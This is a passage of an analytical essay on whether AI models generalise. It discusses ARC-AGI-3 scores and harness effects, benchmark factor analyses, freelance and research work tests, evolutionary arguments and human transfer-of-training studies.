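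$$S = \min\!\Big(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\Big)^2$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not add to the count. In a five-level game, the levels have weights from 1 to 5, and a further cap limits the total to the weighted share of levels completed.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. A model completes the first three levels in 20, 40 and 100 actions, then gets stuck. Its scores for those levels are 100%, 25% and 4%, and its score for the game is $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.04)/15$, or 10.8%, even though it completed most of the levels.

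### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

The April edition of the ARC-AGI-3 paper gives the best score at the benchmark's release as 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The best score first reported was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation had originally compared models with the second-best of the ten human players. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people, would score 6.7%, so the models were failing even at levels designed to be easy.

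Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed very low through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%. Scores then rose extremely fast. Part of the rise depends on the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves.

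| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not reported |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes in its visible replies and discards its hidden reasoning after each move. The alternative, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses older parts of the conversation when it gets too long.

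ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much this matters. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning switched off. It may have done better with reasoning off than at low effort because a model with no hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the standard harness largely tested how well models write down what they will need later.

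A harness can also give a model an unfair advantage. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses, gave them access to only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness from Duke University and zero without it. On another game, it scored zero either way. The researchers had evidently built their understanding of particular games into the harness, and that understanding did not carry over to the other game.

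The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no knowledge of the games. When OpenAI claimed 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, Chollet replied that it was fair to use general-purpose settings available to all of a provider's customers, but not a harness built for the benchmark (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). His distinction seems right if the aim is to test whether a model can master an unfamiliar game, since human players also remember their own reasoning.

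The standard harness gives a fairer measure of progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises many reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) announced the 38.3% score as a tripling, but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be almost fivefold, so OpenAI was probably comparing it with a different starting score.

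Several companies have since scored at or near the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, all in November 2026. It also lists 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches the 99.9% from Astra's run with the Provider Adapter, so the November scores are probably comparable to that run too.

### Quick learning or practice on similar games?

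A model can't have memorised the solutions to private games unless they leaked, and the foundation considers that risk small. ARC Prize also describes behaviour that looks like learning. Astra tracked each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When another research team's harness let it write code, it built small programs for each game. In tu93, it began with a program for navigating the maze, added others for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

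With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected that AI systems might eventually complete the games but would need many more actions than people to explore them. Instead, a strong model tends either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person.

This result seems to weaken Sutskever's claim that models generalise dramatically worse than people, at least in small closed worlds. But the baseline counts only experience gained within the game. By Chollet's definition, a measure of intelligence should also account for earlier practice, and nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games the models had already played.

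The foundation suspects that practice helped models on the earlier tests. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are easy to generate and check by computer, so a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions, perhaps millions of times. The new puzzles in the test may then be close to ones the model has already solved. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzle as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or colours, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours these puzzles assign to those numbers. The model had clearly seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material, but this could have come from the many public puzzles and discussions online, so it doesn't prove that Google trained for the test on purpose.

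Similar doubts apply to the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike Anthropic's earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. It also reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. That was a statistical tie with two other models, and a much smaller gain over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test can't identify what Anthropic used.

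That is the best independent evidence for the practice explanation, but it comes from one person's benchmark and concerns Opus 5, not Astra. The scoring may also account for part of the difference. ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency, so a model that cuts its actions from four times the human number to twice the human number raises its score on a level from 6.25% to 25%. A modest improvement in play can therefore produce a much larger gain on ARC-AGI-3 than on another benchmark.

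Scores on the 25 public games are much less informative. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a system whose builders reported 100% in July 2026, when no model had passed 31% on the private games with the standard harness.

Another objection is that ARC-AGI tests too special a kind of problem, even if each example is new. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made this argument about OpenAI's o3, which had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A solver with enough computing power can try many combinations of basic operations on such a puzzle and test them against the examples, whereas solutions to most problems in life can't be tested in advance. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this by counting every move against the solver. However, its games always respond to the same move in the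 same way, so a model that has worked out the rules can still test its plans without making a move. The foundation acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and goals, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

Most scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model had reached 37.6% by early December 2025, according to ARC Prize, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. Supporters of breadth can say that models are getting better at novelty in general, while supporters of coverage can say that developers are getting faster at building practice material for each new format. Scores on the day a new format appears are better evidence than scores a few months later, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores in March were close to zero.

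Even so, memorised solutions to individual games can't easily explain near-perfect results on private games that differ from the public ones. The models have probably learned general methods for working out a game's rules. It is much less clear whether those methods would help with tasks other than games.

### Do all the scores rise together?

If success on most tests depended on one general ability, a model's scores on those tests would help predict how well it handles an unfamiliar task. Researchers have looked for such an ability in the correlations between benchmark scores.

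Epoch AI's Capabilities Index goes furthest in compressing benchmarks, by giving each model a single number. It assigns a capability $C_m$ to each model, and a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$ to each benchmark, then looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores under the formula

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% on it, and one with 160 should score 88%. At a difficulty of 170, the same models should score 12% and 27%. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. But it assumes that one scale is enough. If a model is excellent at code and poor at reading images, the formula treats the difference as error.

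Other researchers have tested that assumption with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain the correlations between many scores. Psychologists use it on human test results, where people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied it to 591 language models and 12 tests. They found a strong general factor, which was higher in larger models. They left open whether it reflects something like intelligence or only accumulated knowledge and expertise.

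In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues had instead found that three factors fitted their data from 29 models and 27 tasks better than one. The factors were reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Epoch AI also found a second, smaller dimension in its own 2025 analysis of benchmark scores. Anthropic's models stood out on it because they were good at long tasks with software tools but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

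A general factor can appear in test scores without a general ability behind it. Among children of different ages, vocabulary and shoe size rise together, although neither causes the other. Similarly, a company with more money can give its next model more computation, better text and more practice in every subject. The model's scores would then all rise together, even if each skill depended entirely on its own training data.

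*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that preparation for tests can explain some of the shared rise in scores. Newer models did better than older ones on exam questions and school mathematics, even when both had been pre-trained with the same amount of computation. When the researchers gave all the models the same extra practice on relevant tasks, the advantage largely disappeared, so much of the apparent progress had come from training that resembled the tests.

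Training a model on one skill and measuring its other skills tests for a shared ability more directly than correlation does. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics made one model better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effect on another model. A single shared ability would not produce that pattern by itself.

The ARC-AGI results also show that two models can score about the same on older tests and very differently on a newer one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. A difference in harness might explain part of this gap, and the squared scoring exaggerates it.

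Combined scores also depend on which tests go into them. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another widely used average, added a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks in the autumn of 2026. The scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny. Those models may have owed part of their earlier scores to practice on familiar tests, but the new tasks may also simply favour expensive models.

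### Research questions and paid work

In real work, unlike in these tests, somebody other than the test designer wants the result. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors assessed the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

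Doing all of the engineering on a new research question is a considerable achievement, but it is also the part of research most like the coding tasks on which developers train their models. There is no automatic way to check a judgement about what would count as a convincing answer. The case studies therefore fit the view that models do best at the kinds of tasks they were trained on. But there are only two cases, and the original authors may be demanding judges of work on their own questions. It would help to know how often they would reject a capable human researcher's work on the same question if they didn't know who had produced it. Both models also predate Opus 5 and Astra.

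The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median completion time was about 11 hours, and the median price was $200. Each AI agent got the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

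At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. The most common problem was poor quality, but many agents also handed in unfinished work or files that would not open. The agents did better at editing audio, making images and writing reports. They are older than every model in the ARC-AGI-3 table, so the 2.5% is a baseline for measuring progress rather than an estimate of what systems can do a year later.

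### Why usefulness can lag behind scores

Sutskever attributed the gap between evaluations and usefulness to developers choosing training tasks with the evaluations in mind, and to models generalising poorly beyond them. The freelance results are consistent with such a gap. In late November 2025, around the time he spoke, the best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A few weeks earlier, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index had completed only one project in 40. The comparison is rough, because an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes a person five minutes and a freelance project often takes more than a day.

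In August 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used both automated tests and human review to score an AI agent's work on 18 real programming tasks from open-source projects. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, passed the projects' automated tests on 38% of the tasks. The people who reviewed its work found none of it ready to use as it stood. The code often did what it was supposed to do but lacked proper documentation or tests of its own. The automated score overstated the work's usefulness because it covered only part of what the projects needed.

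The training reward could explain METR's result without any failure to generalise. Automated tests reward code that works, so training on them does not particularly encourage good documentation. Developers could reward documentation too, just as Patel suggested they could add environments that reward good judgement. If Sutskever's explanation is right, the same kind of gap would then appear elsewhere.

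Long tasks are also harder for AI systems because the chance of an uncorrected mistake grows with every step. Remote Labor Index projects involve many steps, and the agents had no client to point out problems, such as a broken file, partway through.

The cost of checking matters as well. Suppose a task takes $T$ minutes by hand, checking the model's attempt takes $c$ minutes, and the model succeeds with probability $p$. If a failed attempt has to be redone from scratch, using the model takes $c + (1-p)T$ minutes on average, so it saves time only when

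$$p > \frac{c}{T}$$

If a task takes an hour to do and 15 minutes to check, using a model saves time on average when it succeeds more than 25% of the time. If the check takes 50 minutes, the model has to succeed more than 83% of the time. An improvement from 30% to 80% would then look dramatic on a benchmark but save the user no time, while an improvement to 95% would save some. Usefulness can therefore stay flat for a long time and then rise quickly, without any change in how well models generalise.

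It also helps explain why AI has spread fastest in programming, where running the code is an easy way to check it. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that current reasoning models can automate work in fields where they have enough background knowledge and exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Both conditions hold in programming, and the paper predicts that other fields will follow as companies pay for the data and the checks. Supporters of coverage would expect this pattern.

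Companies may also be slow to use systems that already work. American factories gained little from electric motors until the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations, because they had to reorganise their buildings and machinery first. The economic historian Paul David compared computers to electric motors in this way in 1990. Companies likewise have to give an AI system access to their files, get approval from their lawyers and make someone responsible for the system's mistakes.

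Patel dismissed this explanation in his December 2025 essay. He argued that companies should adopt AI workers as capable as people much faster than they hire humans, since an AI worker could read all of a company's documents in minutes and every copy would have the same skills. Companies hire people all the time, despite the risk of choosing badly. Amodei told him two months later that slow adoption was real but limited. He thought the models were improving very fast, and that their use in the economy was growing somewhat more slowly because large companies have to deal with security, legal approval and staff training.

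Slow adoption can explain why a capable system has little effect on the economy, but not the results of Kirgis and colleagues, METR or the Remote Labor Index. In each case, the researchers gave the agents the work directly and had people judge what they produced, so the failures were due to the systems tested. Most of those systems were outdated by the autumn of 2026, and high scores on ARC-AGI-3 are no substitute for repeating the work tests with newer ones.

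## What do evolution and human learning show?

Humans are the one example of general intelligence that everybody accepts. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to survive and have children. Ability at calculus made no difference to that for almost all of our history, so if we treat evolution as a kind of training, calculus had zero weight in its loss. Yet people can do calculus, which seems to prove that selection on a narrow set of tasks can produce general ability.

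The argument shows that such a thing is possible. People who expect AGI soon often draw the stronger conclusion that it can't be very difficult, since even evolution, a blind process, managed it. Ngo's essay mostly argues against this further step.

### The observers are not a random sample

Ngo replied that our environment was bound to have been sufficient for general intelligence, because otherwise we wouldn't be here to discuss it. Suppose life exists on a vast number of planets. Whether general intelligence arises on one in ten of them or one in a thousand, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did arise. We therefore can't infer from our own existence how much luck was involved, or how many hard-to-copy conditions had to come together.

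Not everyone who studies this kind of reasoning would agree. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that the answer depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. One principle, the self-indication assumption, is that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If we start out thinking that one in ten and one in a thousand are equally likely, they stay equally likely on Ngo's reasoning. Under the self-indication assumption, one in ten becomes a hundred times as likely as one in a thousand, because it implies a hundred times as many inhabited planets with observers. Critics object that the same principle makes us nearly certain of any theory that fills the universe with enough people.

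Ngo accepted that humans would be strong evidence for easy paths if we examined our ancestors' environment and found nothing special about it. But he listed many features that may have helped, including large groups, cooked meat, the need to coordinate while hunting, long childhoods, teaching, sexual selection, nimble fingers and a flexible voice. If all of these had to occur together, a developer would have trouble building an environment with the same effect. Ngo acknowledged that the list is speculative, and it's easy to find special features in any history in hindsight.

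### Giving other animals bigger brains

Ngo considered other species because humans are in a special position. In his thought experiment, an animal is given as many neurons as a human, but its brain stays the same size and weight and needs no energy. Its body stays the same while the structure and content of its brain evolve for about a hundred million years without any contact with humans. If many environments lead easily to general intelligence, many species should develop it under these conditions.

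Ngo expected nearly all of these animals to become cleverer in ways that suit their current lives, but most never to develop advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are too solitary for communication to matter much. Even social species have no rudimentary language, which suggests that language isn't worth much to them. Others lack limbs that could use complicated tools, or would soon get so good at exploiting other animals that more intelligence wouldn't help them.

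One reader of the essay summed up the argument as saying that elephants had big brains and social lives but did not evolve our kind of intelligence. Ngo corrected this. The claim has to be that elephants *wouldn't* get there, because the fact that they didn't tells us very little. If they had got there first, elephants would be asking why primates had not. (Neuron counts alone are a poor guide in any case. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimated in 2014 that an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. But nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for controlling movement, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as ours.)

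Ngo also doubted that the thought experiment fully escapes the original problem. Chimpanzees share most of our evolutionary history, so they also had most of whatever luck we had. Even distant relatives may share some of it. For example, sexual selection is very old. If it is necessary for general intelligence, many animals already have it, but a typical training environment does not. He also suggested that DNA can store so little information that it works as a kind of regularisation, which might push animals away from narrow solutions. If the animals succeeded, that would therefore be weaker evidence for easy paths to general intelligence than it seems.

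A simpler limitation is that nobody can run the experiment. Ngo's prediction that most species would fail is a reasonable guess about biology, but someone who already believed in easy paths could just as reasonably guess the opposite. Some of his reasons for failure, such as a dolphin's lack of hands, also matter less for software, because a developer can give a model access to a keyboard.

### Language does not have to evolve twice

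Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the most important reply to the evolutionary case for hard paths. Putting rich ideas into sounds is of little use unless listeners try to recover them, and vice versa, so evolution had a chicken-and-egg problem. A technological society has the same problem, because it requires abilities that aren't very useful until the society exists. Byrnes suspected that such problems explain why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve. A language model doesn't face them, because it starts with an enormous amount of text from people who have already solved them. GPT-3 had picked up many human-like concepts just by predicting that text.

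Ngo accepted the point and edited his essay to include it. He still thought other features would be hard to supply. Video game characters can't handle objects nearly as freely as a hand can, and a model might need thousands or millions of examples of scientific theories before it could produce new ones in a general way.

Byrnes's reply weakens both sides' arguments from evolution. If models get most of their concepts from human writing, they are not following the route that evolution took. The difficulty of evolution's route is then a poor guide to the difficulty of theirs, and its success is a poor reason to be confident that theirs will work.

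Evolution did not produce mathematicians by itself. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone wrote down a calculation, and a modern student learns calculus only after a decade of lessons. In AI terms, mathematics is in the student's training mixture, although it wasn't in evolution's. We therefore have to look at practice within a lifetime to find out whether people generalise from the tasks they practise to tasks they don't.

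### Practice at one skill rarely improves distant ones

Psychologists have studied whether practice at one task improves performance on others for more than a century. In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth, in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had six people estimate the areas of paper shapes, practise on rectangles of one shape, checking the true area after each guess, and then repeat the original test. All six improved at the practised task, but on triangles, circles and other shapes of similar size, four improved and two got worse.

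One subject's average error on the other shapes fell from 28.0 to 5.2 square centimetres. He had noticed during practice that he tended to guess too low, and correcting for that works on any shape. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice probably spreads only where two tasks have "identical elements", such as this habit. They thought words like "attention" and "memory" cover many separate abilities, and described the mind as a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations. Six people judging the areas of paper shapes are little evidence for such a broad conclusion, although Thorndike and Woodworth also ran experiments on weights, lengths and marking words on a page.

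Much larger studies have found the same pattern. In 2010, Owen and colleagues published a trial of brain-training games with 11,430 participants aged 18 to 60. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a wider range of skills such as memory, attention and mathematics, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions online. After six weeks, both training groups were better at their own games, but neither had gained more than the control group on general tests, so practising a wider range of skills did not help. A commentary from NEJM, the medical publisher, noted that this doesn't debunk every claim for such exercises. Six weeks is also short compared with an education.

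*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combines the results of many such studies, covering 332 samples, 21,968 people and 1,555 measured effects. Near transfer means improvement on tasks similar to the practised one, such as a new memory test after memory training. Far transfer means improvement on quite different tasks, such as reasoning tests after chess lessons. Each effect is how much more the trained group improved than the control group, in standard deviations. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, an effect of 0.12 would be just under two points.

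| Effect measured | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active controls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near transfer from memory training | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Far transfer from memory training | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Far transfer from all programmes | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Publication bias arises because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. An active control group does some other demanding activity, so its members have as much reason as the trained group to expect to improve. The bottom row of the table adds video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise.

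The estimate of exactly zero deserves some caution because, where the corrected estimates gave no good evidence of a benefit, Sala and colleagues generally used the one closest to zero. They admit that such choices are partly arbitrary. Only three of the nine chess samples had an active control group. But the far-transfer effect was 0.04 with active controls and no correction, so the choice of correction can't have hidden a large benefit.

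More focused reviews found similar results. *Working memory training in typically developing children* analysed 41 studies with 2,375 children and again found effects on memory tasks. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* analysed 50 studies of a commercial memory-training program and found close to no far transfer. These reviews share some authors and many experiments, so they do not independently confirm each other.

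School may be an exception. In 2018, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by about one to five points. Sala and colleagues consider the effect of education on general ability modest, and some of Ritchie's earlier work suggests that schooling improves particular skills measured by the tests more than it improves general ability. Still, a year of school is much longer and more varied than any brain-training course, so a supporter of broad training could fairly say that the brain-training studies never tested training this long and varied.

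### People are general because they learn quickly

These studies tested whether practising one task makes people better at another before they have practised it, so it would be odd to conclude from them that people are narrow. Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged that training in one skill might leave a person no better at another but able to improve at it faster, and that they had measured only ability, not speed of improvement.

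A lawyer who retrains as a nurse will get little help from her knowledge of contracts, but she can become a competent nurse in a few years, with far fewer examples than a developer would collect to train a model for the job. Sala and colleagues similarly explain that people who excel in several fields take in knowledge faster and better than others, so they can master each field separately without much transfer between fields.

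If this is right, evolution produced a good learner, which then trains on whatever tasks its life presents. This is close to Baxter's account of learning an inductive bias from many tasks. It also makes it unfair to fault a chess program for not being able to play draughts through transfer alone, because human chess players have to learn draughts too, although they can do so in an afternoon.

People therefore fit the coverage view well in one respect, since they train for nearly every job they do. But they need so little training for each job that nobody has to list the jobs in advance. The human studies also can't show that broad training will fail for models. An adult who starts a six-week memory course has decades of varied experience, so the course resembles a little fine-tuning at the end of a long training run. A network with random starting weights can learn much more from its first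 few thousand tasks.

### How much data do people and models need?

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, uses 100 million words as a rough upper estimate of what a child has heard by early adolescence. A large language model might train on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as much. Amodei acknowledged to Patel that this gap is a puzzle, though he guessed it wouldn't matter in the end.

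Children also see, hear and touch things, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that this closes the gap. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes a second, that comes to about 115 trillion bytes. Fifteen trillion tokens of text are about 60 trillion bytes. But most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, so the total exaggerates how much there is to learn from. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so large amounts of visual data can't be necessary for that.

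Amodei's explanation is that pre-training gives a model some of what evolution gives people. People are born with many brain regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs, whereas a model's weights start out random. He places pre-training and RL somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does over a lifetime, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, it is unfair to compare a model's whole training with a single childhood.

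Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and would not make some of the mistakes that models make. He accepts that evolution could explain this for vision and movement, since all our ancestors needed to see and move well. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Since people also learn those quickly and reliably, he infers that people have a better way of learning.

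Sutskever suggests that part of that better way could be a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can feel that a turn was bad without an instructor. Sutskever describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Emotions may therefore be a simple, robust value function that evolution built in. However, Sutskever also thinks that models could learn the same things through RL without a value function, only more slowly.

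The inference from mathematics is weaker than it looks, because a new skill can rely on old abilities. Geometry uses our sense of space, and programming uses language and planning. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much such prior knowledge matters by changing the appearance of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, keys or enemies, while keeping the rules the same. Players needed about two minutes to finish the original game, but more than 20 minutes without some of these familiar cues. Much of their apparent speed at learning came from knowledge they already had, whether from evolution or from childhood.

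On the other hand, evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit into less than 800 megabytes, and only some of them concern the brain. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model typically take up 140 gigabytes. Whatever evolution gave us has to be compact, more like a learning method with a few strong biases than a trained model. Pre-training may play evolution's part in Amodei's hierarchy, but it produces a huge store of content along with whatever ability to learn develops on the way.

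### Comparisons on equal terms

BabyLM tests what models can do with less data. In the first round, in 2023, teams trained models on either 10 million or 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. The winning design scored higher on the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. So part of the 100,000-fold gap reflects how developers choose to train, since they have had plenty of text and little reason to use less. But the winners went over the same text hundreds of times, which no child does, and from 2025 the organisers allowed only ten passes. A good score on grammar also doesn't mean that a model could learn mathematics or a trade from the amount of data a child gets.

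A direct test of Sutskever's claim would give a person and a trained model the same material about something new to both. Tanzer and colleagues came close in 2023 with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Models received a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in their prompts, and one of the researchers learned the language from the same material. On translation from English into Kalamang, the person scored 57.0 out of 100 on the chrF translation metric, and the best model scored 45.8. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated about as well as that person.

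This is better evidence for Amodei than the comparison of trillions of words with millions, because it measures what a model can learn after its initial training. The near-perfect play on private ARC-AGI-3 games also supports his view. In both cases, though, everything the model had to learn fitted into its prompt and could be learned quickly. A nurse's training takes years, and no published experiment has yet given a person and a model the same long training to see which needs more examples.
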